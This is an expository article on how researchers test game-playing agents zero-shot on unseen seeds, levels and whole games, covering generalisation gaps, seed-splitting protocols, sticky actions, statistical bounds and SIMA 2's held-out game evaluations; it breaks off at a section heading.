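# Testing game-playing agents on games and visual worlds they have not seen

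## What a zero-shot test on unseen games measures

A zero-shot test measures how well a game-playing agent plays a game that was absent from its training. Developers train the agent on one set of games, freeze it, and test it on another. They do this because an agent that scores well on a familiar game may have learned something about games in general or only how to play that game.

Suppose an agent has learned from recordings of people playing several survival games, in which players collect materials, build shelter and fight enemies. Testers put it in a survival game it has never played and tell it to "gather wood". The trees look different from those in the recordings, the menus have a new layout, and a different key may swing the axe. The attempt succeeds if wood appears in the inventory before time runs out. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) reports similar tests, in which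 an agent trained on games such as Valheim was tried in ASKA, a Viking survival game outside the training set.

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for what it does. The *agent* is the system that receives observations and chooses actions. The *environment* is what it acts on, here the running game. An *observation* is whatever reaches the agent at one moment, such as video frames for SIMA 2 or a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells in the abstract puzzle games that *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes. An *action* is a single input, such as a key press or a click. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. In current agents it is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's numerical weights.

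A *title* is a whole game, such as Minecraft or ASKA, and a *level* is one stage of it. Many games generate their levels from a number, the *seed*, so the same seed always gives the same layout or starting setup. An *episode* is one run of play from a starting point to an end.

### Contexts, training sets and test sets

Researchers who test an agent on "unseen" games need to state exactly what it has and has not seen. They usually do this with the contextual Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses to describe a scattered literature in common terms.

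An ordinary Markov decision process describes one fixed environment as a tuple M = (S, A, R, T, p). S is the set of game states, and A is the set of actions. R gives a reward for each step. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and p gives the probabilities of the starting states. A player seldom sees the whole state, since a hill may hide a wolf, for example. A fuller version therefore adds a set of observations O and a function φ that turns the state into what appears on the screen. The policy π assigns a probability to each action, given what the agent has observed. The standard aim is to find the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of rewards over an episode.

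The contextual version adds a set C of contexts, each of which fixes one version of the environment. At the start of an episode, the game draws a context c with probability p(c) and keeps it until the episode ends. The context can affect the starting state, the rules for moving from one state to the next, the rewards and the appearance of the world. Only the set of actions is the same for every c.

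Procgen, OpenAI's suite of 16 arcade-style games with generated levels, is the standard example. Each game is its own contextual process, with the level seed as the context. The usual protocol trains an agent for 25 million steps on 200 fixed seeds, which form the training context set C_train. It then tests the agent on the full range of seeds, C_test, of which the 200 training seeds are a tiny share. Games also use random numbers during play, for example to decide whether a blow lands, but Kirk and colleagues leave that randomness out of the context.

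The same definition also applies to whole games. If an agent plays every game with a keyboard and mouse, the action set stays constant, and a context can be a combination of game, map and saved starting point. The definition no longer applies if a tester switches the agent from a keyboard to a gamepad, because the action set changes.

Write V(π, C′) for the average return of policy π over the contexts in a set C′. A zero-shot problem then consists of a choice of C_train and C_test, with this objective:

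maximise V(π, C_test), having trained only on C_train.

Practice on one set does not guarantee better performance on the other. Kirk and colleagues point out that it is possible to construct a pair of sets for which transfer is impossible without advance knowledge of the test. Suppose the W key moves the player forward in every training context but throws away the player's inventory in every test context. An agent that cannot learn during play will fail, whatever else it knows. A score therefore applies only to a particular pair of sets, and the claim that an agent generalises is incomplete unless it specifies the pair. It especially matters whether the test contexts are new samples from the same source as the training contexts, as in Procgen, or are *out of distribution*, meaning that they differ in kind.

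The wood-gathering test changes several things at once. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey by Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), separates three abilities that might or might not carry over: recognising things whose appearance has changed, producing the intended effect with the controls, and reasoning about rules that have changed. An agent might fail to recognise a stylised brown column as a tree, recognise the tree but press the wrong key, or hit the trunk with bare hands in a game where only an axe yields wood. The test would record the same failure in each case. A test that changes one factor and holds the others constant can show which ability failed, while a test on an entirely new game shows whether the abilities still work together.

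### The generalisation gap

The simplest measure of what an agent loses on unfamiliar contexts is the *generalisation gap*, its average score on training environments minus its average score on held-out ones:

GenGap(π) = V(π, C_train) − V(π, C_test)

In *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023) use a grid of four rooms joined by doorways. The agent can move forward, turn left or turn right, and it has to reach a goal. The context consists of the positions of the doorways, the goal and the agent, and the direction the agent faces. They train on 40 contexts and test on 40 others. Suppose an attempt scores 1 if the agent reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, and three agents produce the following invented results.

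| Agent | Training setups solved | Held-out setups solved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 of 40 (0.90) | 26 of 40 (0.65) | 0.25 |
| B | 26 of 40 (0.65) | 24 of 40 (0.60) | 0.05 |
| Random moves | 4 of 40 (0.10) | 4 of 40 (0.10) | 0.00 |

Agent A plays unseen setups best but has by far the largest gap between its training and test scores. The random mover is useless even though its gap is zero. Kirk and colleagues note that someone about to use an agent in yet another setting might reasonably prefer Agent B, because its training score is a better guide than A's to performance elsewhere. They advise judging agents by test score first and using the gap as a supplement, for instance to separate agents with nearly equal test scores.

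The gap also becomes less meaningful as the two sets grow more different, because subtracting one average from another makes sense only if both are on the same scale. Forty new four-room grids from the same generator are about as hard as the first forty. Tasks in ASKA and Valheim have no common scale of difficulty, so a drop in score between them combines the agent's failure to transfer with any difference in difficulty.

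Results from Weltevrede and colleagues show why a training score cannot stand in for a test score. They trained agents that differed only in how long they kept trying random moves. The agents' training returns were nearly the same, but those that had explored for longer did better on held-out setups. This was true both of setups with doorway layouts the agent had never seen and of setups that kept a familiar grid and goal and changed only the agent's starting position, which the agent could in principle have reached during training.

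### What counts as zero-shot

Researchers use "zero-shot" loosely enough that two scores under the same label may come from quite different tests. Four practices need separating.

The core condition of a zero-shot test is that the network's weights are not updated on the test game. The network plays the unfamiliar game with exactly the weights it had at the end of training.

An agent can still *learn within a session* during a zero-shot test. Its weights don't change, but its input grows as it plays to include earlier observations, actions and their results. An agent that pressed E and saw a menu open can use that fact a minute later. Kirk and colleagues explicitly allow this. Their policy takes the whole history of the episode as input and may adapt within that episode, but not across several. Weltevrede and colleagues rule out any separate adaptation period before scoring starts. ARC-AGI-3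 tests learning within a session directly, since the agent gets no instructions and its score depends on how few actions it needs when it first encounters a game.

In-session learning counts as zero-shot if the test's rules permit it. The rules also have to define where a session begins and ends. Otherwise, if an agent dies, restarts and keeps its notes, one tester might count one long session and another might count two attempts, the second with the benefit of practice.

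*Examples in the prompt* do not change a language model's weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, calls the term "zero-shot transfer" ambiguous because people had used it for methods that show the model demonstrations without updating its weights. The paper uses "zero-shot" only when the model receives just an instruction in words, "one-shot" when it also receives a single demonstration, and "few-shot" when it receives more, typically 10 to 100. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, the same GPT-3 weights reached 64.3% with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

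The equivalent in games is a recording of someone playing the test game. REGENT, a system that Luo and colleagues describe, retrieves such recordings from a held-out game and uses them to guide a pretrained policy without fine-tuning. This is a sensible way to build an agent, but its results on those games are few-shot. A test is still zero-shot if the agent receives an instruction such as "gather wood", but not if it receives a demonstration of wood-gathering in the test game.

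*Fine-tuning before the test* means further training on the test game, and any amount of it makes the test no longer zero-shot. Luo and colleagues cite Multi-Game Decision Transformers, a single policy trained on 41 Atari games and then fine-tuned on five others. That experiment is a useful measure of how much broad training helps an agent learn a new game, but it does not measure zero-shot performance. The source of the extra training data does not matter. The SIMA Team also let its agent train on its own attempts in ASKA, without human demonstrations, and the agent's scores after that training are not zero-shot scores for ASKA.

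Success on many tasks doesn't necessarily show that an agent can play unseen games. DreamerV3, a learning algorithm, handles more than 150 tasks with the same training settings, but it learns a separate policy for each task, and no policy is tested on a game it wasn't trained on.

### Why researchers began testing on unseen games

For years, reinforcement learning researchers usually trained and scored an agent on the same game. The Arcade Learning Environment, released in 2013, let them run a collection of Atari games through one emulator with one set of controls. They typically trained a new agent on each game and reported its score there. This method suited the main question at the time, which was whether an algorithm could learn to play from screen images at all. By 2020, agents had passed human scores on every Atari game in the collection.

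Other branches of machine learning routinely keep training data and test data apart, so they would not have accepted that evidence as a sign of general skill. When researchers separated the two for games, the agents often failed. Kirk and colleagues collect several results, most of them from 2018 to 2020, in which policies did badly after slight changes to their environment or failed on seeds they had not trained on. Many Atari cartridges have built-in modes that alter the rules or the difficulty, and experiments in 2018 found that a policy trained in one mode could fail in another mode of the same game.

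*HackAtari* (2024) introduced 50 variations on 16 Atari games, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) used variations of this kind to make the games easier. Agents that had mastered the original games still failed systematically, and greater difficulty cannot explain those failures. The second paper attributes them to shortcuts, in which an agent picks the right action for the wrong reason. Its title claims rather more than its experiments support, because they concern agents trained on a particular game, and the paper defines "intelligence" narrowly, as the ability to adapt to such simplifications.

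Newer agents start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on text, images and video from the internet. The SIMA Team contrasts their broad transfer with the brittleness of earlier agents that learned from scratch. But pretraining also makes it harder to know whether a game is new to the agent, because the training data may include a walkthrough of it. Atari agents had learned only from their own game, so any other game was certain to be new to them.

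Testers therefore have more to decide than they did in 2013. They choose what to hold out, which could be seeds and levels within a game, whole games or the world's visual appearance. If they can't be confident that any existing game is unfamiliar to the agent, they build new ones and keep them private. They check whether the agent has already been exposed to the test through text, video or near-copies. Then they fix the controls, the prompt, the memory and the number of actions allowed, and run the agent. They compare its score with people's scores and state the uncertainty. Only then can they judge how much the score shows about general competence.

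## Holding out seeds, levels and starting states within a game

The mildest zero-shot test gives the agent a new instance of the game it trained on, such as a new maze, a new arrangement of mines or a new position partway through a level. The rules, controls and art style stay the same as in training. A good score is evidence that the agent learned to play the game's levels in general and did not just memorise the training ones, but it is not evidence about other games. The generalisation gap is easier to interpret than in broader tests, because the training and test levels can come from the same generator.

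### Splitting the seeds

For a game that builds its levels from seeds, the test has four steps.

1. Fix the generator. Testers record the game's version, its difficulty setting and every other option that affects the levels, because the same seed can give a different level once any of these changes.
2. Draw separate seeds for training, validation and testing. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, describe how to do this for any generator with adjustable parameters, by sampling all three sets at random from one distribution.
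3. Train on the training seeds only, and save a copy of the agent, a *checkpoint*, at intervals. Run the checkpoints on the validation seeds, and use those scores to decide which checkpoint to keep and which training settings to use.
4. Freeze the chosen checkpoint, run it on the test seeds, once each or a number of times fixed in advance, and report every run.

The validation set is needed because the best of several noisy scores is usually too high. If ten checkpoints can each solve 60% of levels, and testers try each on its own 50 seeds, the best score will typically be about 70%. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explains that an agent's best score during training on Atari games is likewise a biased estimate, and that removing the bias takes a second, independent evaluation.

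In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) audited the code behind twelve Procgen projects. Eleven tested on held-out levels, but six of those reported a running average over test episodes played during training. This average combines results from several versions of the agent, so it doesn't exactly measure the performance of any one version.

Repeated runs on one seed show how much the agent's own randomness affects its performance on that level, while runs on new seeds show how much performance varies between levels. In Procgen, nothing is random once the seed has fixed the level, so an agent that always takes its most probable action plays a given seed the same way every time, and repeating the run adds no information.

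Testers can also let the agent *sample*, choosing each action with the probability the policy assigns to it. Keshari compared sampling with always taking the most probable action, using the same checkpoints for both. On held-out levels of the Procgen game Miner, sampling averaged 5.93, taking the most probable action averaged 0.60, and random play scored 1.17. In Fruitbot, sampling did worse, scoring 22.89 against 25.79. These agents had trained for 8 million steps, about a third of the usual amount for Procgen's easy setting. The two rules converge as a policy grows more certain, so the difference might well shrink with longer training, but a protocol still has to state the rule. Nine of the eleven codebases that tested on held-out levels inherited sampling from other code.

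### Which instances to test on

Some generators accept only a seed. Kirk and colleagues point out that testers' only meaningful choice is then how many seeds to train on. Testers can train on a single level, a small set, or every seed except a few that they hold out.

Training on a single level and testing on the rest is so hard that Kirk and colleagues found no benchmark with a seed-only generator that uses this setup. Justesen, Torrado and colleagues (2018) tried something close to it in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, using a simple game based on Zelda. Agents trained on one level scored near the maximum on it but often did worse than random play on others. Training on four levels helped only slightly.

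Training on a small set of levels, as in Procgen, tests how well an agent learns general skills from limited practice. Training on everything except a few held-out seeds is much easier, and a good score on those seeds shows little more than that the agent did not memorise its training data. Kirk and colleagues nevertheless think this easier test should replace testing on the training environment as the default throughout reinforcement learning.

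Other games let the researcher set individual features of the world, which allows more targeted tests. Kirk and colleagues give the example of an agent that trains under varying friction and gravity. In each training run, one of the two lies between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1.

| Test | Example | What success can show |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the training distribution | Friction 0.5, gravity 1 | The agent did not just memorise particular instances |
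| New combination of familiar values | Friction 0.5, gravity 0.5 | The agent can handle the two factors together after meeting them separately |
| Outside the training range | Friction 0.2, gravity 0.5 | The agent's skill extends to conditions more extreme than any in training |

Failure is hard to interpret when an agent is tested on values it never met in training. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect a standard reinforcement learning agent to respond correctly to such values. They expect success to require something extra, such as knowledge from related environments or the ability to adapt during play. They also consider it harder to extrapolate to new values of unordered features, such as colour schemes, than of ordered ones, such as friction.

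A seed-only generator cannot support the last two tests, because it is hard to tell whether a given Procgen level contains a new combination of features. Kirk and colleagues therefore favour hybrids. In MiniHack, for example, researchers can specify part of a level in a description language and let the generator fill in the rest. Some hybrids also let researchers control appearance, so they can separately test agents on familiar levels rendered in new ways.

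### Fixed starts and memorised actions

In the original Arcade Learning Environment, every episode of an Atari game began from the same state, and in almost all games the same sequence of button presses always produced the same result. An agent could therefore do well by finding one good sequence and replaying it, without using the screen.

Machado and colleagues built an algorithm called the Brute to do this. It stores the action sequences it has tried in a tree, follows the best one found so far, and occasionally deviates at random to look for a better one. Under an earlier evaluation protocol, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 Atari games.

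They then added *sticky actions*, which make the game ignore the agent's new action and repeat its previous one with probability 0.25 at each step. A memorised sequence soon stops matching the state of the game, but an agent that responds to the screen can correct itself. The scores of DQN, a standard deep learning agent, illustrate this.

| Game | Brute, fixed | Brute, sticky | DQN, fixed | DQN, sticky |
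|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Varying only the starting state is a weaker remedy. Some researchers began each test episode with a random number of idle steps, or from positions sampled from a person's play. Machado and colleagues note that the game is still deterministic after the start, so methods like the Brute still perform well. In Freeway, the idle steps have no effect. New starting positions also change the possible score. A full game of Pong can yield 21 points, but a game that starts late cannot, so scores from different starting states need a common scale before averaging.

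*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019), the Procgen study, reproduced the problem with whole levels. The researchers trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, in which completing one level led to the next and any failure ended the episode. The agents became competent at the first several levels in most games, but tests with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing that applied to the game's levels in general.

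### How many training levels an agent needs

CoinRun was one of the first environments to let researchers measure memorisation precisely. In this platform game, the agent starts at the left of a level and must reach a coin at the right without hitting an obstacle. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one on an unlimited supply. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, so those with fewer levels saw each one more often. The researchers averaged each final score over 10,000 episodes and repeated the experiment five times with new training sets. They also compared a three-layer network with a deeper one. The table gives scores out of 100.

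| Training levels | Simple network, training | Simple network, held out | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks were nearly perfect on those levels but failed on about a third of new ones. The deeper network needed about 4,000 levels to come within two points of its training score, and with that many the simpler network was still twelve points short. So the number of levels needed depends on the agent as well as the game.

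The number of training levels an agent needs to generalize varies between games. In randomly generated mazes, an agent trained on 16,000 levels scored 99.2 in training and 87.5 on held-out mazes, and the gap disappeared only at about 128,000 training levels.

The Procgen study repeated the experiment on 16 games with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted small sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. Because the full experiment took too much computation to run routinely, Cobbe and colleagues recommended 200 training levels on the easy setting and 500 on the hard one, a number chosen to be near the point where generalisation begins to take effect. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) gives a similar figure for Procgen, over 10,000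 levels, but reports that 1,000 are enough in MiniGrid, a set of simpler grid worlds.

These results come from agents that learned each game from scratch, and a model that already knows what a ladder or a coin is may need far fewer levels. Agents trained from scratch can still memorise their training levels, though. When Keshari extended training on the Procgen game Heist to 25 million steps, the score on training levels rose to 6.94, about double the 3.54 of random play, but the score on held-out levels stayed indistinguishable from random play.

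### Two recent designs

Two studies have applied these tests to pretrained models. In *Odysseus*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model, which takes images and text as input, on the first five levels of Super Mario Land, rewarding it for moving forward. Its average progress on those levels rose from 270 to 1,512, out of a possible 2,316. They then ran three tests, each further from the training conditions than the one before.

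| Test | Instances | Gain over the original model |
|---|---|---|
| New positions in the five training levels | 50 game states collected by hand | 32.2% |
| Five other levels of Super Mario Land | 50 game states collected by hand | 41.5% |
| Super Mario Bros. | All 32 levels, from the start | 23.1% |

The gains are relative to the original model's score in each setting, so the larger figure for the other five levels does not mean that the agent played them better than the training levels. The 32.2% gain is also not directly comparable with the more than fivefold improvement from the usual starting points, because an agent that starts partway through a level has less distance left to cover. But the difference is large enough to suggest that much of the trained skill was tied to familiar stretches of play.

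The five test levels were unseen only during reinforcement learning. Before that stage, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 5,000 frames from walkthrough videos of all ten levels. The leak may have mattered little, because the fine-tuning did not improve play by itself, but the fine-tuning did make the later training more effective. Super Mario Bros. was not in the fine-tuning data, so the gain there, though modest, is better evidence of transfer.

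Wang, Wu and Xu (2025), in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, trained a small language model on grid puzzles without telling it the rules. The agent revises a written rulebook and strategy guide every five episodes based on what worked, and reinforcement learning adjusts its weights. The researchers trained it on 32 seeds per game and tested it on 32 new ones, with eight attempts at each. In Minesweeper, its success rate was 53.5% on training layouts and 50.4% on new ones. In FrozenLake, where the player crosses a grid while avoiding holes, the rates were 97.3% and 93.8%.

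The Minesweeper drop is too small to distinguish from chance. Even if all 256 playthroughs were independent, the difference between two such scores would have a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points, and the eight attempts at each layout are not independent. The test can still rule out a collapse like the one in CoinRun with 100 levels. More training variety seemed to help, as the peak success rate in Minesweeper rose from 54% to 62% when Wang and colleagues trained on 128 seeds.

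They also tested the FrozenLake agent on Minesweeper with its weights frozen. It reached 46.9%, against 25.8% for the original model with the true rules in its prompt. But the agent kept revising its rulebook between Minesweeper episodes, so this was not a zero-shot test as Kirk and colleagues define it. The 46.9% reflects both practice at Minesweeper and whatever carried over from FrozenLake.

### Faults and their signs

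Splitting levels by seed can still leak training levels into the test set if the generator gives near-identical levels for different seeds. The Minesweeper boards in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* have 25 squares and three mines, which allows 2,300 arrangements, or only 319 if rotations and mirror images count as the same. With 32 random training boards and 32 test boards, about three of the test boards would be rotated or mirrored copies of training boards. That is unlikely to have changed the result much, but a simpler generator could fill a test set with such copies. Testers can look for them by comparing the starting screens of all the seeds and by checking whether the agent does better on test levels that resemble training levels.

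A generator may also change between versions, so that the same seeds produce different levels. One sign of this is a shift in a frozen agent's score on its own training seeds after an update. Saving the first frame of each level with its seed makes the change easy to spot. Changes to the rules of play also matter. A later version of the Arcade Learning Environment introduced sticky actions, which *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for training Atari agents, switches on by default. *Dopamine* reports that sticky actions usually lower scores, so results from before and after the change are not comparable.

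Published seed lists are a problem because anyone can train on them, deliberately or not. Procgen's code is public and its usual split is well known. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still describes that split, with training on levels 0 to 199 and testing on levels from 200 onwards. The open-ended test range helps because there is no short list to memorise. Where a list exists, testers can draw fresh seeds after the agent is frozen and see whether its score falls. According to *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), the organisers of a 2020 Procgen competition made four new games for the evaluation.

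The most common fault is probably tuning on the test seeds. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020), which proposes a way of choosing training levels, describes comparing settings of its method by their average return on Procgen's test levels. Those levels came from the full range of seeds, so the method had little chance to fit particular ones, but the winning setting's score is still biased upward because it was picked as the best of several. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, found that the best settings can depend strongly on the random seeds used for tuning, and they recommend separate seeds for tuning and testing. This takes almost no effort. In *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the tuning program adds 100,000 to its seed numbers so that they don't overlap with the evaluation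 seeds. A score inflated by tuning will tend to drop when the same checkpoint plays new seeds.

### What a perfect score on 50 seeds allows

Suppose an agent solves all 50 of its test levels. Its true failure rate could still be well above zero. If it fails on a fraction p of all the levels the generator can produce, the probability of no failures in 50 independent draws is (1 − p)^50. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest failure rate that the result does not exclude at 95% confidence:

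p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058, or about 6%.

An agent that fails on 3% of levels would still pass all 50 seeds in a test about 22% of the time. Testers need 299 seeds without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. When an agent has no failures, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is approximately three divided by the number of seeds.

The calculation assumes 50 different levels. Five successful runs on each of ten seeds also make 50 successes, but they test only ten levels, so the bound on the share of levels the agent fails rises to 26%. Near-identical levels weaken the bound in the same way. An agent may also fail because a level is unsolvable. Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of Procgen levels are solvable, so a few may not be.

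The bound covers only levels from that generator at those settings, however many seeds the testers use. Estimating uncertainty across different games requires a separate calculation, in which the number of games matters more than the number of seeds.

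## Choosing whole games the agent was not trained on

Testing an agent on new seeds measures its skill at only one game, however many seeds it passes. To find out whether that skill carries over to other games, testers hold out whole titles, which can differ from the training games in visuals, menus, rules and goals all at once. Commercial games do not come from a common generator, so testers cannot draw a fair random sample of them, and the meaning of the score depends largely on which titles they choose. For example, an unseen puzzle game with its own rules is a far harder test than an unseen survival game much like one in the training set.

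### What makes a title suitable

The game should be new to the model. The most reliable sign is a release date after the model's *training cutoff*, the date its training data ends, because players can't post walkthroughs before they can play the game. The relevant release date is the first day outsiders could play any version. For many games, that is the start of *early access*, when a studio sells an unfinished game while continuing to develop it.

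An older game should at least have little coverage online. Coverage is very uneven. For *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) collected 40,000 hours of public gameplay videos with the player's gamepad inputs shown in an overlay. The videos span more than 1,000 games, but only 91 games have over 100 hours and only 15 have over 1,000 hours. An obscure game is safer than a famous one, though a model may still have read reviews or forum posts about it.

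The test game should also differ from the training games, and testers should say whether it differs in appearance, menus, controls or rules. Luo and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2026) that trained models in 120 configurations, varying the amount of gameplay data, the diversity of the game worlds and the size of the model. Training on more diverse worlds helped the models in related worlds but brought limited gains in distant ones. Success in a game similar to the training games is therefore weak evidence that an agent will succeed in a very different one.

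Testers also need the studio's permission. The SIMA Team at Google DeepMind used commercial games under licences that specifically covered training and evaluating its agent.

Finally, researchers need a way to tell whether the agent succeeded. Research environments can report their internal state, so a program can check, for example, whether wood has entered the inventory. Commercial games seldom expose this information. For those games, *SIMA 2* describes programs written to read on-screen pop-ups and menus, or to look for particular pixel colours or inputs. Where no such signal existed, five people independently judged a video of each attempt.

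An agent can pass an automatic check out of habit rather than by following the instruction. Google DeepMind (2024) tested a version of SIMA 1, the predecessor of SIMA 2, that had received no language training or instructions. It still often gathered resources, so it could pass "gather wood" without understanding the request. For SIMA 2, the team tightened its checks by requiring the confirming text to stay on the screen for several seconds on suitable tasks, and by limiting how many actions the agent could take after finishing some tasks.

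These criteria conflict. Minecraft is easy to score because researchers have built tools that read its internal state. They built them partly because the game is popular, which is also why there are many Minecraft guides online. A game that few people have written about usually needs new, hand-written checks, which can cover only outcomes visible on the screen.

Using a new game causes other problems. While testers negotiate a licence, more is published about the game. A game in early access keeps changing, so testers who do not keep a copy of the version they used may be unable to repeat the test a year later. The less a game resembles the training games, the more likely the agent is to fail every task. If agents score zero on every task, testers can't tell which ability was missing or which agent is slightly better.

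### Leaving out one game at a time

A team that already has licences for several games can test transfer without finding another. Google DeepMind did this with SIMA 1, an agent announced in March 2024 that followed short instructions such as "go to the campfire" in a range of 3D games. *Leave-one-out testing* on a collection of N games has four steps.

1. Train an agent on every game except game i, then test it on game i.
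2. Train a *specialist* on game i alone, and test it on the same tasks.
3. Divide the first agent's success rate by the specialist's.
4. Repeat for each of the N games and average the ratios.

Write π₋ᵢ for the agent that never trained on game i and σᵢ for the specialist. The ratio for game i is then

rᵢ = V(π₋ᵢ, i) / V(σᵢ, i),

where V is the average score, as before. A ratio of 1 means that training on the other games did as much good as training on game i itself. On average, Google DeepMind reported, the agent that had never trained on a game did nearly as well on it as the specialist.

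Each game is held out in turn, so the result does not depend on one lucky or unlucky choice. But an average ratio can be misleading. Suppose the specialist completes 50% of tasks in one game and the other agent completes 30%, a ratio of 0.6. In a second game, the specialist completes 10% and the other agent 12%, a ratio of 1.2. The average is 0.9, which suggests near-complete transfer, although the agent did only 60% as well as the specialist in the only game that either played at all well. A specialist is also a modest standard, since it learns from one game's data. Google DeepMind said that SIMA 1 needed more research to reach human levels in both seen and unseen games.

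The design also limits how unfamiliar a test game can be, because all N games come from one team's collection and the team develops its interface and training method with all of them in mind. That may help explain why SIMA 1 looked much weaker in games from outside its collection a year and a half later. In ASKA, the Viking survival game, it could generally do only the simplest tasks, such as opening the map or picking up an object right beside it. The later tests were also harder in other ways, so the results are not directly comparable.

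Leave-one-out testing suited SIMA 1 better than it would suit an agent built on a large language model. SIMA 1 had a pretrained image encoder but learned its language from annotated gameplay, so leaving out a game removed most of what the agent could have learned about it. A Gemini-based agent keeps whatever it learned about the game in pretraining. The method also takes a lot of compute, because N games require N training runs for the agents and another N for the specialists.

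### SIMA 2's held-out games

Google DeepMind announced SIMA 2 in November 2025 and published the technical paper in December. The SIMA Team made the agent by further training Gemini Flash-Lite, one of the company's smaller models, mostly on recordings of people playing. The training set covered ten environments, of which three were research environments (Construction Lab, Playhouse and WorldLab) and seven were commercial games (Valheim, No Man's Sky, Space Engineers, Satisfactory, Hydroneer, Wobbly Life and Goat Simulator 3). A later stage of reinforcement learning used only these environments.

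The team then tried the agent in three games outside the set, besides scenes from Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds.

| Game | What was new | What was familiar | How the team judged success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASKA | Visuals, menus and some mechanics | Gathering, crafting, building and combat | Programs that check the screen and the agent's inputs |
| Minecraft, through the MineDojo benchmark | Blocky appearance, absent from game training | Minecraft material in Gemini's pretraining | The game's internal state |
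| The Gunk | Dark visuals, a linear story and a suction tool | Walking and using tools | No success rate; a person gave instructions by hand |

The team chose ASKA because it entered early access only in June 2024, and argued that it was therefore entirely new to Gemini as well as to SIMA 2. But the paper gives no training cutoff for the underlying Gemini model, and ASKA had been on sale for about 17 months when Google DeepMind announced the agent. The release date makes it less likely that Gemini encountered the game in training, but doesn't rule it out. ASKA is also fairly similar to the training games, which include Valheim, another Viking survival game.

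For Minecraft, the team took 50 tasks from MineDojo's combat, harvesting and technology categories and ran each with 15 seeds, giving 750 starting setups. SIMA 2 completed 26 of the 50 tasks. SIMA 1 completed two, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider.

We can't work out the success rate from that count. If a type counts as completed after a single success, and the agent tried each setup once, 26 completed types could mean anything from 26 successes in 750 attempts (3.5%) to 390 (52%). *SIMA 2* gives the success rates only in a chart. Its text says that the agent beat SIMA 1 by "over 10%" in both ASKA and MineDojo, presumably meaning percentage points. The agent's success rate on the Minecraft tasks would then be between 10% and 52%, well short of reliable play, though people new to the games also failed most of the tasks they tried.

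Individual tasks show which skills carried over from training. When SIMA 2 was told to find a campfire in ASKA, it looked around, noticed a possible campfire in the distance, walked over and reported that it had found one. SIMA 1 had seen campfires in training but struggled to recognise one in ASKA's art style. SIMA 2 could also pick the right buttons in menus it had never seen by reading their labels.

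The comparison cannot show why SIMA 2 did better, because the agents differ in their underlying model, training data and training method. As a control, the team ran Gemini models without training on gameplay, after considerable work on the prompts. Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% of tasks and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%. Knowing about games did not enable these models to control them, so the recordings of human play must have supplied much of SIMA 2's ability to act.

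But those two percentages come from the ten training environments, so they are not a baseline for the held-out results in ASKA and Minecraft. The paper doesn't report a run of Gemini without the game training on the held-out tasks, which would have shown how much of SIMA 2's score there depended on that training.

The Gunk is the most distant of the three games and provides the weakest evidence. The player is a scavenger who clears slime from a planet with a suction device. People at Google DeepMind guided SIMA 2 one instruction at a time through the first 15 to 20 minutes and stopped at a checkpoint called "Campsite". The agent climbed ledges, jumped gaps and worked out from the words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" on the screen that it had to hold down the left mouse button. These new actions suggest that SIMA 2 can read an unfamiliar interface. But people supplied the plan, and they may have rephrased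 or repeated instructions when something went wrong. Without a count of attempts, nobody can compare this performance with the agent's performance elsewhere.

Licensing also seems to have influenced the choice of games. ASKA and The Gunk came through one partner, Thunderful Games. The team also thanks the companies behind Eco, Road 96, Steamworld Build and Teardown, but gives no scores for those games. A team that tests an agent on many unseen games can avoid suspicion of picking the best results if it names the games before the first run.

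### What Game-TARS and NitroGen count as unseen

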